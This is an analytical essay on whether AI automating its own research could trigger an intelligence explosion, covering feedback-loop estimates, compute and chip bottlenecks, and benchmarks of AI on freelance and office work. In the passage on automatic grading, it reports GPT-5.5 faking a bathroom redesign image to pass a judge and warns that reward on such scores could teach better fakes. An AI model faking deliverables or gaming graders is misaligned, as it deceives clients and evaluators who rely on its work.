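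Suppose a laboratory's research effort rises by 1%, *r* is 1 and *c* is 6.5. Its algorithms become 1% more efficient and its models gain 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 20%, the gain adds another 1.3%, more than the original 1%, and the next round adds even more. If each point raises effort by only 10%, the rounds add 0.65%, then 0.42%, and each later round adds less, approaching zero.

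### How strong it seems to be

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They got 6.5 for *c* by comparing models' index scores with the computing power used to train them, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing power. With these values, the loop sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

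Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since multiplied research effort by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point corresponds to an increase of about 9% (ln 4 ÷ 16). To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by nearly twelve.

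With *e* at 9%, the product is about 0.56. A loop of that strength fades if nothing else grows, but it still multiplies the effect of outside inputs. An extra 1% of research effort leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, totaling about 2.3%. In the long run, a laboratory whose staff and chips grow steadily would therefore improve its algorithms about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help, even though the loop is not self-sustaining.

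Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They have almost no direct evidence on *e*, and they think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The uplift is also in people's productivity, which is only part of research effort.

The value of *r* is no more certain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. If the true figure is tenfold and research inputs only triple, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold for *e* falls to 0.07, below the 9% estimate. But inputs may now be growing much faster, which would lower *r* unless algorithmic progress sped up to match. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

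*e* is also probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points does not show this kind of change. If AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, *e* would have risen from 0.06 to 0.17, which is above the threshold.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model have since told METR that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That would roughly meet the condition if the model were 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the model is probably further ahead, and the required uplift grows with the lead, to about 22-fold at 20 points.

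Spending data offer another way to estimate *e*. Older studies imply that one extra index point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the same model. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, *e* depends on this figure and on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. At 35%, a laboratory would pass the threshold once that share reached about half, while at 16% it would fall just short even if it spent its whole budget on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share, though a company could probably calculate it from its own accounts.

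### What happens if AI does all the research

Most earlier work on the loop starts with a laboratory that has already automated all its research. If its algorithms then need half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, so *e* × *c* equals 1, and *r* alone determines whether progress speeds up (*r* above 1) or slows down (*r* below 1).

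According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, researchers usually infer *r* from history by checking whether algorithms improved faster than the research effort behind them grew. If they did, *r* was above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that *r* was probably above 1 for AI software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two subfields reach down to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are compatible with a loop that fades even after full automation.

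Chan and colleagues worked out how fast progress would become if the central estimates were right. They started from the current pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Averaged over the three subfields, the estimates imply that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes | Months since full automation |
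|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 |

After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. But if we continue the table, infinitely many more doublings fit into the following two months, so the formula must fail at some point, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available, and there is a limit to how fast chips can run.

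The averaged estimates also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume the pace at most doubles, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If we impose that limit and keep *r* the same, progress takes just under two years to become ten times as fast.

The calculation also leaves out any initial jump when AI researchers vastly outnumber the people they replace, which could make the acceleration faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day and that an AI system needs at most about five million to do a day of research. OpenAI's chips could then run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

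The estimates of *r* may be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on larger computers. The estimates also rely on imperfect measures of research effort, such as the number of people publishing papers in a field. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher than estimated.

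In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's example, no number of first-year computer science students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency (how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

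Progress can accelerate only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but the tasks people do still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same computing power over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the tasks, but their share shrinks, so progress can accelerate without research ever becoming fully automated.

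Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. They did so in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations reflect noisy and conflicting historical data. The largest source of uncertainty is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

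The capability estimate is probably less secure than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 always failed at some tasks close to its horizon, so the share of work left to humans may shrink more slowly than the 60% figure implies.

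### Whether ideas can replace experiments

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Because *r* accounts only for diminishing returns, any of the other three could still slow a laboratory with an *r* well above 1.

Data may hold back AI research less than it does other fields. The supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. But in coding and mathematics, reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts. An AI system working on biology, by contrast, might have to wait for someone to run a physical experiment.

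Computing power is harder to do without. Our researcher has to train a model to find out whether a new order of training data works. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments accounted for 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs for the other 10%. If a laboratory replaced 1,000 people with a million AI researchers and kept the same computing power for experiments, each AI researcher would have a thousandth as much as each person had. The AI researchers would have to make up for this by choosing and designing experiments far better.

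*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily substitute between computing power and researchers should respond by buying much more computing power per researcher. The companies did so, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At any value above 1, a fixed supply of experimental compute would not by itself stop AI research from speeding itself up.

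They then assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so a laboratory needs a certain number of experiments close to frontier scale. The price of each one rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they make experiments and frontier training runs cheaper in the same proportion.

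Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could distort both estimates. The higher estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

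How much AI research could speed itself up without more chips depends largely on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. If a laboratory can trust experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale, it can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models. But a single improvement in prediction only postpones the chip shortage. To avoid it, AI researchers would have to keep improving those predictions.

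### How far a fixed supply of chips can go

Even a good algorithm may be of little use without a larger computer. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

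This finding could greatly weaken the case that AI research can accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. If efficiency grew only at the scale-independent rate, Tadepalli's return for efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

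However, past research may exaggerate this dependence. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they had reason to look for algorithms that would work well on larger computers. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found.

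The loop could also start strongly and then stall because AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The run would still cost 50.5% as much as before, making it only about twice as efficient, and further work on the same process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", particularly where AI can check improvements cheaply. Progress would look self-sustaining during a spurt, then slow down unless AI had learned to improve the other process.

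Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier run can last three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast as today, algorithmic efficiency would double about every two weeks. It would double six to seven times during a three-month run, so the model would be out of date before it was finished.

A laboratory could respond by improving existing models after their initial training, which takes less time than starting again. It could also use better algorithms to shorten its runs. But on the same chips, a two-week run uses about a sixth of the computation of a three-month run. Much of the algorithmic gain would therefore go into finishing sooner instead of producing a more capable model. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either approach could help.

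### Chips, power and buildings

More chips would ease most of these limits, but a laboratory can't produce them by improving its software. Chip design is largely done on computers, but making chips, building data centres and connecting them to the grid also require factories, machinery and manual labour. World computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but the factories and power supplies that growth depends on take years to build. Local opposition can also stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026.

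An AI laboratory can pay for more chips without an AI-driven boom in the whole economy. Better models bring in revenue and attract investors, and the laboratory can spend that money on computing power for the next round of research. Laboratories already do this, but it makes AI research depend on customers and investors, and the spending may eventually become too large for the economy to support.

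Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on the authors' judgment, that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. If these estimates are right, the loop most likely to keep accelerating is the one that depends most on physical production.

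These loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. Software and hardware research could then accelerate together even if neither could accelerate alone.

Software and hardware progress could accelerate together even if neither could accelerate alone. Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up further software improvements by 0.7%, and that the same is true of hardware. Both figures are below 1%, so progress in either field alone would slow down. Now suppose that 1% better hardware also speeds up software research by 0.4%, because it provides more computing power for experiments, and that 1% better software speeds up hardware research by the same amount. If both fields improve by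 1%, further improvements in each arrive 1.1% faster, which is enough for both to accelerate.

More generally, let *a* and *b* be the effects of software and hardware on their own progress, both below 1, and let *x* and *y* be their effects on each other. The two fields accelerate together if:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) < *xy*

In the example, 0.09 is less than 0.16, so the condition holds. Automating more tasks in either field can raise these effects. Partially automating both fields could therefore meet the condition when automating only one to the same degree would not. But if slow work in chip factories halved the benefit that hardware gets from better software, *xy* would fall to 0.08 and progress in both fields would eventually slow.

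Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automated software research and introduced 5% automation in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. Chan and colleagues see this as indirect evidence that such tasks need not stop an intelligence explosion, though they note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow progress.

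A real economy can't grow infinitely, so the six years are better read as a sign of how strongly the loops reinforce one another than as a forecast. The 5% is more relevant to the order in which work is automated, because an economy with so little automation outside software research would still rely on people for nearly all its other work, including building the factories and power stations that supply the laboratories.

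## Whether AI research would be automated before other work

Davidson and colleagues assumed the gap between software research and other sectors rather than deriving it. Whether such a gap could open depends on what makes research hard. If a laboratory can train the necessary abilities one at a time, AI could take over a researcher's job while still doing bookkeeping badly. If research requires general competence, an AI system that could replace the researcher could also replace most other people who work on computers.

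### Why research might come first

Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before other work because it is digital, measurable and commercially valuable, and because AI companies have plenty of their own data on it. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know the work firsthand but whose companies are trying to automate it.

AI research is easier to automate than nursing because it is digital, but so are bookkeeping and drafting contracts. Its advantage over other office work is that people do so much of it in text. An AI researcher writes code, types commands and reads logs, all of which a language model can handle directly. An architect spends much of the day in visual programs designed for people using a mouse. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter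 for visual computer use than for its main tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon on the main tasks would therefore have a horizon of three to eight minutes on visual computer use.

Only part of AI research has clear measures of success, since nobody can quickly check whether a researcher picked the right idea. Some other office work is also easy to check. For example, accounts have to balance, and a web page either loads or doesn't. Ease of checking therefore separates AI research from management or biology more clearly than from accounting.

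The main commercial reason to automate AI research is the hope of selling a better model than competitors have, because the savings on researchers' pay would be comparatively small. If the leading companies employed 5,000 researchers at $1 million each, replacing them all would save $5 billion a year, whereas the 1.7 million software engineers in the United States earn about $226 billion a year at the median pay of $133,000 that Epoch AI gives. The hope of a better model is a strong motive if automated researchers can produce one without many more chips. Otherwise, a company might earn more by using the same chips to serve customers such as accountants.

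High pay does affect where companies use expensive AI first. At October's rate, OpenAI's median researcher would use about $600,000 of agent time over 250 working days. Few firms would spend that much to help a bookkeeper. Highly paid work will lose some of this advantage if AI becomes cheaper to run.

Data may be the hardest advantage for other sectors to match. An AI laboratory owns its code, experiment logs and internal discussions, including records of failed attempts that researchers rarely publish. Law firms and hospitals have similar records, but the laboratory has to buy access to them, and clients or patients may object. The laboratory's staff can also recognise bad AI research themselves, whereas they would need outside experts to judge a contract or a diagnosis.

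Research also tolerates failure unusually well. If an agent tries 100 ideas and 99 fail, the one success may justify all the attempts, as long as somebody can identify it. A payroll system that failed that often would be useless. Large training runs are an exception, since one mistake can waste months of computing. A laboratory also doesn't need a licensed professional to sign off on an experiment, whereas many countries require this for audits and prescriptions.

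### Whether a researcher needs every other skill

Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people wrongly think of research as abstract reasoning, which AI is already good at, and overlook most of what researchers do. To take over a whole research job, AI would also have to use ordinary software, coordinate with a team and keep a complicated project on course for a long time, so they expect many routine jobs to be automated first.

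Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for that occupation and judged whether each needed only abstract reasoning, which they defined to include writing, coding and mathematics. Six of the tasks did, including only one of the five most important. They then asked GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations and concluded that much of the work in those jobs, too, was physical or required more independent action than abstract reasoning does.

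Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research. The tasks that failed the test include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes, none of which AI research involves. The argument therefore has to rest on coordination, software use and long projects. A laboratory staffed by AI systems would still have to carry out long projects, but it could avoid some of the coordination and software use, because programs need not win over human colleagues and can exchange data without clicking through menus.

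AI's uneven progress, fast at Anthropic and barely visible at most other firms, doesn't necessarily refute Erdil and Barnett, because their claim is about automating the whole job. Suppose AI can do 95% of our researcher's tasks, and the other 5% consists of setting priorities and handling unprecedented situations. An AI system that mastered the last 5% might also be able to run a sales department. In that case, AI would take over most research tasks early, but it would take over the whole job at about the same time as many other jobs.

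People who expect AI research to be automated first can accept this and still expect an early acceleration, because research can speed up a lot before its last tasks are automated. But early progress isn't proof that the last tasks will be automated early too.

Erdil and Barnett also expected that AI companies would find it more profitable to automate ordinary office tasks than to build Nobel-level assistants for biologists and doctors. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) says the industry has since concentrated on coding and AI research. This is only weak evidence against their forecast, because a company that improves AI's coding ability is pursuing the automation of both ordinary paid work and AI research.

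### Whether AI can learn other jobs without doing them

Reed takes nearly the opposite view of ability, that AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise and shows little sign of a general intelligence that carries over from one field to another. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while losing at tic-tac-toe. Companies add many skills one at a time. Mechanize, a firm that sells training environments for AI, says one engineer spends a week on each environment, which is meant to fix a single failure seen in a leading model.

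AI could learn coding easily because the internet contains the code itself. For most jobs, it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, many people have written about raising money for a start-up, but there is no public step-by-step record of thousands of these negotiations and their outcomes.

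Reed therefore concludes that AI researchers shut inside a data centre could not make AI superhuman at most other work. They could raise its scores on tests of that work, but would not know whether its real ability had improved. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. As an example, Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the coding solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. He adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek that some information, such as what buyers will prefer, doesn't exist until they choose, so no simulation can supply it.

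Reed credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with a similar view, that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". Patel also treats as evidence the laboratories' practice of building commercially valuable skills into their models one by one. They would have less reason to do this if they expected the models to pick up new jobs easily.

Reed, Erdil and Barnett all expect AI to spread through the economy before it surpasses people at everything, but Reed's argument supports a different order of automation from Erdil and Barnett's. Research should be automated late if it draws on the same broad abilities as other jobs, but early if ability comes from practice, because AI companies can practise research more than any other work. Reed accepts that full automation of AI research may be near but denies that general superintelligence would soon follow.

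One reply is that future AI may need much less practice. A model that needs 10,000 examples to learn a kind of negotiation, and can observe ten a week, would take 19 years. If better algorithms let it learn from 100 examples, it would take ten weeks. Reed answers that even a vast improvement does not help if there are no examples. That is true inside a sealed data centre, but a system that learned on the job would start collecting examples on its first day. Its remaining difficulty would be delay, because if a deal takes two years to prove good or bad, the system has to wait that long for its first result however efficiently it learns.

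Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They would at least have games, software and public data, and it is unclear how much more variety they would need.

Another reply is that AI can build its own practice problems. At the expert workshop behind CSET's report, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments. Building them by hand would have taken one engineer about 20 years at Mechanize's rate of a week each. But AI-built environments may teach the wrong lessons, since AI did badly when METR asked it to design evaluations.

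The sealed data centre is also an unlikely starting point, because AI companies already have customers in many professions and could learn from how those customers use the product if they agreed to share the data. Reed makes this point himself. He expects companies either to gather data through customers or to compete directly in one industry after another, both of which would take longer than rewriting an algorithm.

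### How algorithms can speed up alone

Cunningham and colleagues have turned this possibility into a condition. In their model, better algorithms raise both narrow and broad capabilities, but only the narrow ones help find further algorithms. To see whether broad capability accelerates along with the algorithms, we need two numbers:

- *a* is the percentage by which the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency changes when efficiency rises by 1%.
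- *b* is the percentage by which the *pass-through* changes when efficiency rises by 1%. The pass-through is how much broad capability gains from a 1% improvement in algorithms.

Algorithms accelerate by themselves if *a* is above 0. Broad capability grows at the rate of algorithmic progress multiplied by the pass-through, so it accelerates only if:

*a* + *b* > 0

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is −0.5. Each improvement then helps to find the next one, but does less and less for the rest of the economy. With all starting values set to 1, the paces diverge as follows:

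| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pass-through | Pace of broad progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

After ten doublings, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start, while broad capability improves at about an eighth of its starting rate. With moderate spillover (*b* = −0.1), the pass-through only halves over ten doublings, and broad capability ends up improving twice as fast as at the start. If *b* is 0, progress in broad capability speeds up exactly as much as progress in algorithms.

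Cunningham and colleagues think *b* could be negative because AI may run short of data for practical work before it runs short of data for optimising algorithms. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. In these terms, Reed argues that *b* would be strongly negative for a laboratory cut off from the economy. Deployment could raise *b*, since customers generate data and the money to collect more, but nobody seems to have measured *b*.

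The condition concerns speed, so it can't by itself determine which work would be automated first. Broad capability might already be high enough for most office work when algorithmic progress begins to accelerate. Even if broad capability grew slowly after that, few office jobs could be left for people. Whether this is plausible depends on how well AI does those jobs now.

### How well AI does other computer-based work

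Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 complete projects from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

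*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. About eight months later, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The best result therefore rose from 6 to about 38 successes on 240 projects. Some of the increase may come from a better set-up, which gave agents more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other two models.

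AI looks far stronger on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, than on the Remote Labor Index. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval by February 2026. It scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval favours well-defined tasks with a clear end, while the index's freelance projects often require video, sound or three-dimensional models. AI can therefore be as good as a professional at writing a report but do very badly at designing a ring, and it may well automate some office tasks before the harder parts of AI research.

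Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could do the jobs it is based on. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The freelance index leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client or long-term evaluation. These projects most resemble the long tail of our researcher's job, so the index makes freelance work look easier to automate than it is.

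An experiment with automatic grading shows why such work is also hard to train on. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To catch this, a judge would have to open the three-dimensional model and look at its shape, and AI is still bad at operating the software needed to do that.

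The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company compare two training methods. But if the company rewarded a model for high scores from the judge, the model might just learn to make better fakes. Much of the engineering in AI research doesn't have this problem, because a program can measure speed or error directly.

One of Epoch AI's writers tried AI on three tasks from his own job in February, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

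- Claude Code rebuilt a web tool for an economic model with over 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in all, the writer would still rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. It copied the main text to the first one and then made up the footnotes.

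This is one person's judgement of models that companies have since replaced, but the order of difficulty is still informative. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to take over routine jobs on its way to research. Here AI did worst on the last task, two hours of clerical copying and pasting. It got further with a complicated piece of software, and the writer expected it to master the software first.

### Whether the gap is growing

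The answer depends partly on whether we measure the gap in years or in task length. Epoch AI reports that horizons for visual computer use have been doubling about twice a year, roughly as fast as METR's main horizons. At that pace, a horizon that is 40 to 100 times shorter stays 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or about three years. The gap in task length still widens. After two years, a five-hour horizon would have grown to 80 hours and a three-minute horizon to 48 minutes.

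We can't extend this comparison to all office work. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer. AI took minutes to finish some work that takes people hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A time horizon has no clear meaning for work like this, so we can't use METR's doubling rate to predict when AI will be able to do it.

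Success rates do not show a widening gap. Between March and October, the share of four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 13% to 35%, which multiplied the odds of success by 3.6. The best score on the freelance index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% over a similar period, which multiplied the odds by 7.3. Scores on freelance work started much lower and appear to have improved at least as fast.

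That comparison is rough because the two periods barely overlap, OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and part of the freelance gain may come from the new set-up. The best evidence on the other side is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before at well-defined, easily checked tasks. If progress on harder-to-check work has not sped up as much, the gap between the two kinds of work is growing. Finding out would require giving each new model research projects and other office projects under the same rules and having human experts grade both.

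### What researchers expect

CSET held its closed-door workshop in July 2025 with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some thought it self-evident that AI highly capable at AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others thought that companies would first have to collect data and adapt their systems for each field, at great expense. CSET calls this "last-mile" data, and thinks a company could conceivably automate its research fully and still lack the data to use the resulting systems in other fields.

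The workshop report traces the disagreement to whether AI can learn a new task from few examples and whether it can avoid the slow trial and error that even the best human experts rely on. If it can do both, broad abilities could follow soon after automated research. Otherwise, there would be a delay, which governments could use to prepare. CSET suggests tracking whether AI learns from less data as research becomes more automated, and how well training in simulation carries over to real work.

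Participants could interpret the same evidence as support for either slow or fast progress. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard in 2025, those who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor tools that companies would soon improve. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a new record in computer and browser use. That favours those who expected fast progress on this example, though a sceptic could reply that some other weakness will take its place.

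In the "expanding pie" scenario that CSET describes, research would never be fully automated. AI takes over some research activities, but people then discover that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might go very fast and still need people, even after AI had taken over occupations whose tasks change less.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others came from the rest of the industry and from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field identified themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the paper's charts.

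Seventeen participants described a similar path: AI first becomes very good at programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One thought that a model that excelled at coding would need only a little more work to excel at AI research. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these fifteen said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

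Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers know the newest systems better, but people who believe in that path are also more likely to join such companies, and they gain if investors believe in it too. Only 14% of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. The team found some invitees through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. The interviews also covered AI research and its risks, not whether work such as accounting or law would be automated later, so they are only indirect evidence about which would be automated first.

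The participants' most useful evidence on which work would be automated first may be their predictions about who would get to use the AI. Of the 20 with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. One reason to keep the models private was the shortage of computing power. A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If companies kept the models for that reason, AI research could be automated first simply because nobody else could buy the AI.

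Other participants thought that companies would need the revenue. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that AI companies know so little about other fields that they have strong reasons to sell to outsiders instead of automating those fields themselves. A company can also sell one kind of ability and hold back another. For example, Anthropic sells Fable 5 with deliberate limits on its use for frontier AI research, yet the model has the highest published score on the freelance index.

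## How automating one sector differs from automating the economy

If a laboratory automated its research before other employers had automated much, it could still hire people for everything its AI systems couldn't do. An economy that automates all its sectors together has no such outside supply of labour. This is one of several reasons we can't predict the effects of automating AI research by scaling down the effects of automating everything, or the reverse.

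### What a small sector can leave to others

A small sector can pay people to do the tasks that AI can't, but across a whole economy those tasks limit output, because there are only so many people to do them. For example, a laboratory that needs 1,000 of a country's 500,000 electricians to build a data centre can hire them at roughly the going rate. But if AI let every business in the country do ten times as much desk work, and they all wanted new buildings, together they would need more electricians than exist. Electricians' wages would rise, and the expansion would have to wait until more people trained or robots could do the wiring.

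Economists make the same distinction in their calculations. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth. When they studied single industries, such as carmaking, they assumed that each was too small to change the cost of labour relative to machines. For private business as a whole, they let that cost change. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford. Benjamin Jones, a different economist, devised the model behind the ceiling on research speed.)

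AI research employs a small share of electricians and lawyers but buys a large share of advanced chips. If several laboratories double their chip orders at once, they bid against one another for the output of a few factories and drive up the price.

Automating a small sector also has little effect on other people's pay. If the leading laboratories replaced 5,000 researchers, the number of people looking for work would rise by about 0.003% of the American labour force of some 170 million. The researchers might earn much less in their next jobs, but accountants' pay wouldn't noticeably change. If AI replaced a third of all workers, those workers would compete for the remaining jobs, which could lower pay even in work that AI couldn't do. Wages across the economy could therefore stay steady even if a laboratory no longer employed any researchers.

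### Why a tenfold improvement can add so little

Suppose a sector that accounts for 0.2% of an economy's output becomes ten times as productive. Economists often estimate the effect with Hulten's rule, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

percentage gain in total output ≈ sector's share of output × percentage gain in its productivity

The rule is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes. We can apply it to a large change by dividing it into many small steps. If the sector's share stays at 0.2% throughout, the total gain is 0.2% × ln 10, or about 0.46%.

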